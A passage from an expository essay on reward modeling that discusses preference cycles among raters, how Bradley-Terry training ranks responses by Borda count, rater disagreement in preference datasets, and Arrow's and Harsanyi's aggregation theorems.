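A language model can write a huge number of responses to one prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They start with at least three raters who each pick a ranking at random. The probability of at least one cycle among n responses is then at least

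1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding every cycle therefore shrinks exponentially.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which lets some responses be more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking each response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, a rater puts A first half the time and then B second two-thirds of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/3. The theorem still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

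This is because the responses can be divided into separate groups of three. Under either assumption, raters' rankings of one group are independent of their rankings of another, so each group is another chance for a cycle. With three raters and equal weights, a group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18. Thirty responses make ten groups, and the probability that all ten avoid a cycle is 56%. With 300 responses, the probability that all hundred groups avoid one is 0.3%.

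Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. By their standard, a score only has to rank responses as the majority does, without matching any percentages, so their conclusion would also apply to alternatives to the Bradley-Terry formula. But the conclusion depends heavily on their theorem's assumptions about the raters.

In the Luce model, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. So a single score exactly represents the preferences of the population of raters, and the cycles appear only because a panel is a small sample of that population.

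For example, suppose A scores 1 point more than B, so that 73% of the population prefers A. A majority of a three-person panel will still prefer B about 18% of the time by chance. For a panel of 101 people, this happens less than once in a million. In the theorem, the panel stays the same size while the number of responses grows without limit, so eventually many responses are too close in score for the panel to rank reliably. If those few raters are the only people who matter, their cycles are real. But developers usually want a panel to represent a much larger group, and in this model that group has no cycles except by chance.

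### More raters

The theorem shows that cycles become certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) misdescribes it as a result about a growing number of raters. Adding raters usually makes cycles less likely. For three responses, Tsetlin and colleagues prove that the chance of a cycle in a panel tends to zero as the panel grows, unless the population's own majorities form a cycle, which a large panel will reproduce, or the population is evenly split on all three pairs. Completely random rankings are the worst case of such an even split, so a large panel has at most an 8.8% chance of a cycle if the population has none of its own. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that random rankings are also the worst case with more than three responses.

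A small panel can produce a cycle that the population doesn't have if the population is nearly tied between two responses. In an example adapted from Tsetlin and colleagues, 52% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 24% rank them C, A, B, and 24% rank them B, C, A. The population prefers A to B and B to C by 76 to 24, and A to C by 52 to 48. In about a third of panels of 101 people, a majority would prefer C to A, completing a cycle. With 10,001 people, that would happen in about one in 30,000 panels.

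Whether cycles form also depends on how opinions vary. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each rater prefers whichever is closer to their ideal length. If the number of raters is odd, the majority always agrees with the rater whose ideal is in the middle, because everyone on one side of that rater votes the same way as that rater. So no cycle can occur, however many responses there are. The Luce model can't describe such raters, since it treats a response of 210 words as unrelated to one of 200.

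### Does the best response belong to a cycle?

A single cycle can prevent any score from matching every majority, yet have no effect on which response should come first. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. A beats B with 51% of the vote, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%, but D beats all three with between 51% and 53%. A response that beats every other one is called a Condorcet winner. A reward model that scored D highest would make the right choice despite the cycle among the other three, and so would the methods that train on comparisons without a score.

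Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as responses multiply, but much more slowly. With three raters and n responses, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses. This again assumes the Luce model. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) points out that other patterns of opinion can make a winner certain, or much less likely than random rankings would. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig of 15 voters whose opinions followed a pattern common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty.

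Real votes usually have a Condorcet winner too. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one in 86% of a large collection of rankings that included sports results as well as votes. In more than half of the exceptions, some option was unbeaten but tied with another. The rate varied greatly by subject, and only 37% of the rankings of cities had a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that the usual counting method almost always elects the Condorcet winner in American elections where voters rank the candidates. That is only modestly reassuring about language models, because public elections have many voters and few candidates, while reward-model data has few raters and a vast number of possible responses.

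### Votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena shows visitors responses from two unnamed language models and asks which is better. In about 33,000 early conversations with 20 models, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three weak ones. GPT4All-13B-Snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat ChatGLM-6B, which beat GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. The 190 possible pairs of models averaged only about 170 votes each, including ties, so the cycle could easily be due to chance. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also examined early Chatbot Arena votes and found a clear winner, as in Liu and colleagues' example. GPT-4 beat every other model in the paper's selection. Strong and moderate stochastic transitivity both failed, but the examples of failure involved weak models.

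Xing made a more careful measurement with later votes. The data contained 57,477 comparisons, 31% of them ties. Xing dropped the ties and every pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. In these votes, the cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log odds, the figure mentioned earlier.

Some of this had to be noise, because a finite number of votes never matches a set of scores exactly. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and used them to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes, with each pair keeping its real number of votes. These scores allow no true cycles, but the cyclic part still averaged 2.5% in the simulations. It rarely reached the 4.2% in the real votes (p = 0.008), so a single score per model almost certainly doesn't fit the preferences exactly.

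The misfit is tiny, however. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. The corrected loss is about a sixtieth of the 0.08 bits lost in the two-to-one cycle. A forecaster would lose about as much by predicting an even split when the true split was 52 to 48.

The statistical evidence also depends somewhat on how Xing treats the data. It holds up if the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100, but weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The cyclic part exceeded the amount expected from noise by the most on coding prompts (8.1% against 4.5%), but there were too few votes to be confident of this (p = 0.088). There was no excess on mathematical prompts.

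Most importantly, these are scores for models, averaged over many prompts and voters, while a reward model scores single responses. Averaging can create cycles. Suppose everyone agrees about every response, and models A, B and C rank in that order on coding prompts, B, C, A on poems, and C, A, B on requests for advice. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts, even though a reward model could score every response perfectly.

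Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles. If the responses of models A, B and C form a cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the other direction on the rest, every pair of models ends up with an even split, and the averaged preferences have no cyclic part. The small misfit in Xing's data therefore supports leaderboards that give each model one score, but it is only weak evidence of how often the responses to a single prompt form cycles.

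### Panels that judge the same outputs

Counting cycles requires several people to judge the same three or more responses to one prompt. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *TASTE*, where two groups of five professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. Each group judged overall preference and narrower criteria such as typography and colour, with 80 prompts for each criterion.

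The majority preferences of the five designers contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Five people ranking four images at random would produce one on 21% of prompts. In both groups, the rate was 15% for overall preference and lowest for typography. Zhu and colleagues also drew random sets of five people and four items from older datasets, and found cycles in 6.0% of sets for photo-style AI images, 10.7% for sushi and 14.6% for films.

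These rates are higher than they would be for three images, because four images contain four sets of three, of which up to two can be cyclic. A rate of 15% per prompt therefore means that between about 4% and 8% of the sets of three were cyclic. Many of the cycles may also depend on which designers happened to be on the panel. Nearly half of all pairs split the designers three to two, so the majority would have reversed if one designer on the larger side had chosen differently. No individual designer's choices in the released data contain a cycle, so the cycles didn't come from inconsistent individuals. This consistency may only reflect the procedure, in which designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled.

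A low cycle rate shows that a score can match majority preferences, but not that people agree. If 60% of people share one ranking and 40% share the opposite one, the larger faction wins every comparison and no cycle occurs. Factions produce cycles only if there are at least three of them, with rankings that conflict in a circular way. Zhu and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from cycle rates below the random level that people have a weak shared ranking plus individual noise, rather than factions with conflicting tastes.

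Five raters are also too few to detect most real cycles. If a population were divided equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's example, a random panel of five would show the cycle only 37% of the time, compared with 88% for a panel of 25.

For text, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected judgments on roughly that scale. It contains 31,250 human judgments of language models' open-ended responses. Some are grades from 1 to 5, with 25 people grading each response, and others compare two responses and record whether the preference is strong or weak. Data like these could be used to estimate directly how often majority preferences form cycles, as long as the same people judged at least three responses to each prompt.

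### Cycles that a reward model can't see

A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and calculates the score from that list, so two responses with the same representation get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that this affects which cycles cause problems.

A reward model's extra loss, compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true preference probability for every pair, splits exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that the model can detect but that its scores don't match. If these preferences contain cycles, no choice of scores can reduce the agreement cost to zero.

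Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the two-to-one cycle. Each response has two yes-or-no features: A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has both. A reward model that detects only the first feature can't distinguish A from C. A beats B two to one, but C loses to B two to one, so on average the merged pair ties with B. The merged data contain no cycle and equal scores fit them perfectly, so the whole loss of 0.08 bits per comparison is embedding loss.

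A reward model that detects both features can tell all three responses apart, so it has no embedding loss. But the preferences among them form a cycle, and the model still does best by giving them equal scores. The same 0.08 bits of loss remains, now counted as agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues tested whether real data follow this pattern, using people's ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They represented each item with a standard text encoder and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, adding dimensions reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which they take as evidence that a representation can have too many.

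Cycles alone can't explain that last result. If a richer representation keeps everything in the simpler one, a reward model can still give the same scores as before, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. If the total loss does rise, either the richer representation has lost some of the old detail or the scores are not the best available. The second explanation applies to the DPO tests, where Dong and colleagues averaged a fixed language model's implicit scores instead of finding the best scores for each representation. With limited data, a richer representation could also lead a reward model to fit noise, but that could happen even if the preferences had no cycles.

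Training also changes which responses need comparing. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting scores and making high-scoring responses more common. Over ten rounds, the total extra loss rose, while the agreement cost rose for some representations and fell for others. A developer who measures the cycle rate before training therefore can't assume it will stay the same. It might well rise if training leaves mostly good responses of similar quality, because small panels are most likely to produce cycles when responses are nearly tied.

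## What does a score learned from many people measure?

A reward model gives each response one score even when raters disagree, so training combines their preferences whether or not the developer chose the method. The Bradley-Terry loss in effect applies a voting rule that ranks responses by how often they beat the other responses in the training data. This ranking can differ a lot from one based on how much the responses are worth to people on average.

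### How much do raters disagree?

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and newer figures are similar. In *TaP* (2025), people who could also declare a tie agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters graded both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one response much better while others found the other much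 better. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it showed more agreement than there had been among the raters.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the pairs on which raters disagreed to find the causes, and often found more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater mistakes.

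Reading the responses can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. A reader will notice that one response is longer whether the raters have firm tastes about length or picked almost at random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters often contradicted their own earlier choices, so much of the disagreement between people could also occur within one person.

Reward models don't reflect these divisions well. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favored one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. One large public model from the Skywork series gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when raters agreed and 0.76 when most raters had called the pair a tie. Developers often keep only the majority's verdict, which makes a three-to-one vote look the same as a unanimous one. Training on every rater's verdict made the models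 less confident overall, but they still failed to distinguish divided pairs from those where raters agreed.

### The score ranks responses by their share of wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with "hidden context", Bradley-Terry training produces a pooled score that ranks responses by their Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is never given to the reward model, such as who the rater is, their mood, or which instructions they followed. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here it is a response's average share of wins against the other responses.

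The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. The proof builds on a fact from the discussion of misfits, that the best fit makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Let g(s) be the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a response with score s, averaged over all the responses X it could face:

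g(s) = average over X of 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r(X)))

This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with s. (Each response is also compared with itself, which counts as half a win.) The best fit makes g(r(A)) equal to A's actual share of wins and g(r(B)) equal to B's. So A scores higher than B exactly when A has the larger share of wins.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

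| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other two responses, but B gets the highest score because it has the highest average win rate. The fitted scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. These scores imply that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. Without C in the data, A would score 0.20 higher than B.

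Oddly, C can determine whether A or B scores higher, even though nobody ranks C first. Every rater prefers B to C, so comparisons with C add to B's wins. If A and B are equally common in the data, B scores higher than A once C makes up more than 10% of the responses.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's implicit scores follow the same rule. It also gives an example in which raising one response's frequency from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two responses.

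They also looked for such reversals in surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer option, then calculated the Borda ranking for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The test is somewhat artificial, because people who say they are "not too likely" to buy an electric car are describing themselves, not choosing the answer they would like to receive. But it suggests that ordinary patterns of opinion can produce these reversals.

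Ranking B first isn't necessarily a mistake. A is the last choice of 45% of raters, while B is nobody's. Whether B is better on average depends on how much each group cares:

| Response | Value to the 55% | Value to the 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B, first case | 9 | 10 | 9.45 |
| C, first case | 0 | 9 | 4.05 |
| A, second case | 10 | 9 | 9.55 |
| B, second case | 1 | 10 | 5.05 |
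| C, second case | 0 | 9.5 | 4.28 |

The rankings are the same in both cases, so the scores are too, but B has the highest average value in the first case and A has it in the second. Training still puts B first in the second case, even though the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the learned score can rank responses differently from average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

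The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who like A best pretended to rank C above B, A would score highest, with an average win share of 55%, compared with 50% for C and 45% for B.

### Slight preferences and strong needs

With only two responses, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, which ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

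Suppose the grant information is a nuisance worth −1 to 80% of users and is worth 20 to the other 20%. Its average value per user is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of users prefer the response without it, so that response scores higher by log 4, about 1.39. The gap would be the same if the information were worth 2,000 to each user in that 20%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a rater's contribution to a response's Borda count is the share of other responses that the rater likes less. That share can't exceed 1, however much the rater needs the response. They tested this in a simulation where options had positions from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their position to everyone, while the rest were worth twice their position to half the people and nothing to the other half. The option at position 1 had the highest average value, which was 1, but its Borda count was lower than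 that of the option at 0.5, which was worth 0.5 to everyone. The scores the model learned closely followed the Borda count.

Limiting each rater's influence can also help. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and giving more weight to stronger preferences would encourage raters to exaggerate. In the admissions example, though, the limit leads to clearly worse advice.

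Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters picked the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others, and a reward model trained on all the comparisons isn't given the instruction behind each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts. Training only on the harmlessness comparisons reduced this to 4%, but that model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. Pooling two goals can therefore leave a model vulnerable to jailbreaks, but this result doesn't specifically test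 the Borda theorem, because other ways of averaging the goals could also produce a rate between 4% and 52%.

### Why anonymous comparisons hide the types of rater

If each comparison comes from a random, unnamed rater, even unlimited data determine only the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other in each pair. Very different populations can produce the same probabilities, so a better training method can't recover average utility from the same data.

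In an example from Shirali and colleagues, each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that person's own utilities. For 90% of people, response B is better than A by 0.5. The other 10% find B offensive and value it 10.5 below A. On average, B is therefore worse by 0.6. But the larger group picks B 62% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so 56% of all choices are for B.

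A second population, in which everyone values B 0.24 above A, would also pick B 56% of the time. A method that uses only these choices cannot distinguish the two populations, so it must recommend the same response to both and will be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data.

Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with utility. For each person in the population, one of their proofs adds 99 people who are indifferent to everything and multiplies the original person's utilities by 100. The average utilities stay the same, but every preference probability is now between 49.5% and 50.5%. Adding more indifferent people, and scaling the utilities to match, brings the probabilities as close to 50% as one likes without changing the averages,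 so no fixed number of comparisons is always enough to find their order.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a shorter proof that the types of rater can't be recovered. Suppose half of raters like long responses and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Raters would split evenly on every pair of responses, just as they would if both halves felt ten times as strongly or if nobody cared about length.

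Assuming a small, fixed number of rater types might narrow the possibilities, but *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that even for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, researchers don't fully understand when the types can be recovered.

### What extra labels can recover

Adding more unnamed raters to the same pair doesn't solve this. If each rater is drawn independently at random, 1,000 verdicts on one pair give a precise estimate of how raters split, but no other information about them. Learning more requires knowing which answers came from the same person or what type of person gave them.

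Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that asking the same raters about the same pair again helps show why they split evenly. An even split can mean that everyone wavers, that two camps firmly disagree, or that raters see no difference and guess because the form has no option for a tie. Two different raters disagree half the time in all three cases. People who waver or guess also contradict their own earlier answers half the time, while members of firm camps never do. The gap between how often raters disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves therefore measures how much of the split is lasting. Letting raters declare a tie separates the guessers from the waverers.

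The method assumes that only a rater's lasting preference links their two answers, so someone who remembers and repeats an earlier guess would appear to have a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. It also needs many answers per pair, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that in many public datasets each rater judges a different set of responses.

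Shirali and colleagues need less from each rater. Their first method uses two comparisons by the same person, which can involve different prompts. From many such pairs, a model learns how a person's choice in one comparison predicts their choice in another, and uses this to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people. This variation pulls the pooled split towards even, so the majority can be modest even when the average gap is large. The method adds a correction for this effect, which DPO lacks.

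In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average utility. But the correction is an approximation and works best when people's utilities are similar. In the 90–10 example, the true share who choose B is 56%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 35% when applied to the true average utility gap, and adding the correction gives 72%, which is not much closer.

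Their second method recovers average utility exactly, given enough data, but needs a verdict from every type of rater on every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Imagine three equally common types who judge summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries both have an average value of 1.33 across people, while medium ones have an average of 1. But people choose medium over short 50.3% of the time, and medium over long equally often, so a single score learned from everyone's choices ranks medium first.

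The unanimous verdicts give a different result. All three types choose medium over short with probability 0.73 × 0.05 × 0.73, or about 2.5%, and all three choose short with probability of about 6.9%. So 73% of the unanimous verdicts favour short, which corresponds to log odds of 1. This equals the total value of short to the three types, 4, minus the total value of medium, 3, because multiplying the odds for each type adds their utility gaps.

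The three types agree on only 9.4% of these comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains a language model directly on the verdicts, using a loss that depends on the responses only through the model's probabilities for them. A developer could instead use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but would then have to train and store several models.

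In a test with Llama-3-8B, three simulated types of rater preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on unanimous verdicts agreed with the true average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on verdicts from randomly chosen types. But the researchers kept drawing new verdicts on each pair until the types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Real raters also aren't labeled by type.

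Another remedy is to ask people to choose among three responses. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a result from economics that the mix of types can then be recovered even if each person makes only one choice. This requires enough variety in the responses, and utilities that are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for utilities that follow a multivariate normal distribution. Researchers can learn how people's liking for one response relates to their liking for another from choices among three responses, but not from pairwise choices.

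The pet example shows why the third option helps. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish its dog lovers and cat lovers from indifferent people, because every pair splits evenly in both cases. But when choosing among all three responses, indifferent people would pick each one a third of the time, while in the example "dog" gets half the choices. A developer who fits a model that allows for different types of people can infer that those who like "cat" also like "feline".

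Even perfect knowledge of the types might not let us measure need. In these models, a large utility gap means a person chooses very consistently. But people can be just as consistent about something trivial, as in Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example. And the 10% who found response B offensive would pick it about once in 36,000 tries, so no realistic number of repeated questions could distinguish their gap of 10.5 from a gap of 8.

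### When does the score match average utility?

The pooled score ranks responses by average utility under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat each person's utility for a response as the population's average plus a personal deviation. If these deviations are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response, the ranking holds, except for some unusual distributions. This is because the chance of A beating B then depends only on the difference between their averages. A response with a higher average is more likely to beat any other response it is compared with, so it has a larger share of wins, whichever other responses are in the data.

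This guarantees only the order of the scores. The gaps between scores also match only if the deviations follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that produces Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly.

The order is also right if every rater's utilities span the same range and rise in equal steps from the worst response to the best. In the example with 55% and 45%, suppose each rater values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0. B is then the right choice, because its average is 1.45, compared with 1.1 for A and 0.45 for C. These averages are twice the win shares, so they give the same order.

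The score is also roughly right if nobody has strong preferences. When a person's utility gap is small, the Bradley-Terry formula is nearly linear, and the chance of choosing A is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the gap. Averaging these chances over people is then almost the same as averaging the gaps. At a gap of 1, the linear approximation gives 75% and the formula gives 73%, but at a gap of 4 the approximation gives 150%, which is impossible.

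A pooled score is therefore easiest to defend when raters are trying to judge the same thing and make independent mistakes of similar size. If they are judging which of several explanations is clearest, for instance, averaging their verdicts removes much of the error. The score is least reliable when one response matters far more to a minority than to everyone else, as with the grant information. Raters' verdicts don't reveal this, because a student who urgently needs the information and one who is mildly curious about it both pick the response that includes it.

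## Can disagreeing raters be combined into one fair utility?

Training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their share of wins, which can go against both the majority and the average value of the responses. Two theorems from the 1950s bear on whether a better rule for combining raters exists. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. John Harsanyi proved that anyone who meets a different list must add up people's utilities. The theorems are compatible because Arrow's rules use only rankings, while Harsanyi starts with utilities.

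### Arrow's theorem

A rule in Arrow's sense takes each person's ranking of the options and returns a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any rankings people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
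- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

A short argument proves this for three raters and any rule that treats all raters alike and all responses alike. Arrow's proof covers every rule without a dictator. Under independence, a rule of the simpler kind must handle every two-to-one split on a pair the same way, by siding with the majority, siding with the minority or declaring a tie. Suppose the three raters rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every pair splits two to one, so siding with the majority produces a cycle, and siding with the minority produces the reverse cycle. The rule must therefore declare a tie on every two-to-one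 split. But if two raters rank the responses A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B, then A ties with C and C ties with B, so A must tie with B even though all three raters prefer A.

Each familiar rule gives up one of the conditions:

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Social ordering |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Always follow one chosen rater | Non-dictatorship |
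| Always return the same ranking | Weak Pareto |
| Majority vote, but only where everyone prefers the response closest to their ideal length | Unrestricted domain |

A reward model can't produce a cycle, because its scores always put the responses in some order. Training violates independence instead, because the scores follow the Borda count. In the earlier example, 55% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, so B gets the highest score. If the 45% moved C to last place, ranking the responses B, A, C, nobody's preference between A and B would change. But A's average share of wins would rise from 55% to 77.5%, while B's would stay at 72.5%, so A would get the highest score.

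This apparent flaw could be an advantage. People who rank A last probably dislike it more than people who rank it second, but under independence the rule can't use that information. Lehtinen argues in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that the theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of its conditions isn't normatively acceptable, and independence is the obvious one to question.

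The theorem leaves open whether pooled scores are useful and how common cycles are. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against the "naive" conclusion that systems can't rely on direct input from the public, because which conditions matter depends on the decision. They also point out that training a reward model is very different from holding an election. Voters rank a fixed list of candidates, while each rater sees only a few of the unlimited possible responses, and the reward model must then score responses that nobody has seen. Even a rule that met all of Arrow's conditions wouldn't solve the problem of scoring those unseen responses.

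### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 starts with people whose preferences between lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so that each person has a utility and prefers the lottery with the higher average. As Mongin (1994) states it, the theorem adds an observer who judges on behalf of everyone. The observer's preferences meet the same conditions, and the observer is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that

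observer's utility = w₁ × (utility of person 1) + w₂ × (utility of person 2) + … + a constant

where the w's are fixed weights. A small example shows why. Response A is worth 1 to one rater and 0 to another, B is worth 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.5 to both. Each rater is indifferent between getting C and tossing a coin between A and B, so the observer must be indifferent too. C's score must therefore lie exactly halfway between the scores of A and B, as it does in a weighted sum.

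The example also shows what some people find unfair about the theorem. An observer who treats the two raters alike gives A and B the same score, so C gets that score too. Someone who cares about equality would rank C first, because it is the only response that gives both raters something. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which is about what goals to build into an AI, recommends giving up the wish for a separate equality term, arguing that the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind it. But an intuition that C is better than A is also a reason to doubt the axioms. Anyone who holds it, or who uses an objective that protects the worst-off group, has to reject either the independence condition for lotteries or the rule that the observer is indifferent whenever everyone else is.

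Harsanyi avoids Arrow's result partly because his theorem covers only a single set of utilities, and the weights could be different for another set. Arrow wanted a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, with an independence condition that links the rule's results across sets. To turn Harsanyi's weighted sum into a general rule, someone has to choose weights for every case, which means deciding how one person's unit of utility compares with another's.

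That decision can't come from the utilities themselves, because the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is arbitrary. In the college admissions example, information about the Pell Grant was worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the other 20%, for an average of 3.2. If we rescale the utilities so that everyone's gap between the two responses is 1, the average becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and leaving the information out is now better, even though no individual's preferences have changed. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when people supply full utilities, if those utilities can't be compared between people.

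Whether utilities can be compared between people is an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Arrow's view that such comparison "has no meaning", while Sen thought a planner could be justified in using comparable measures of welfare. Sen also doubted that Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, because a utility that summarises someone's choices between gambles may not measure how well off they are. John Broome calls this "the standard objection", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assuming that it extends to lotteries. That may answer Sen, but it doesn't help a developer, because a utilitarian ranking already requires comparable utilities. Raters' verdicts don't show how strongly one person prefers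 one response to another, let alone how that strength compares with another person's.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

Arrow's Pareto condition requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. This seems to be a minimal requirement for a reward model. Bradley-Terry training meets it when all raters compare all pairs consistently and the model can give each response any score, because a response that everyone prefers to another also wins a larger share of its comparisons.

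Real reward models can't assign scores so freely, because they calculate each score from a representation of the response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, assume that the score is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that each rater's preferences follow a sum of the same features with that rater's own weights. They prove that training can then produce a model that scores one response below another even though every rater prefers the first.

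Their construction is easier to follow if we call its two features detail and warmth. It begins with three responses:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

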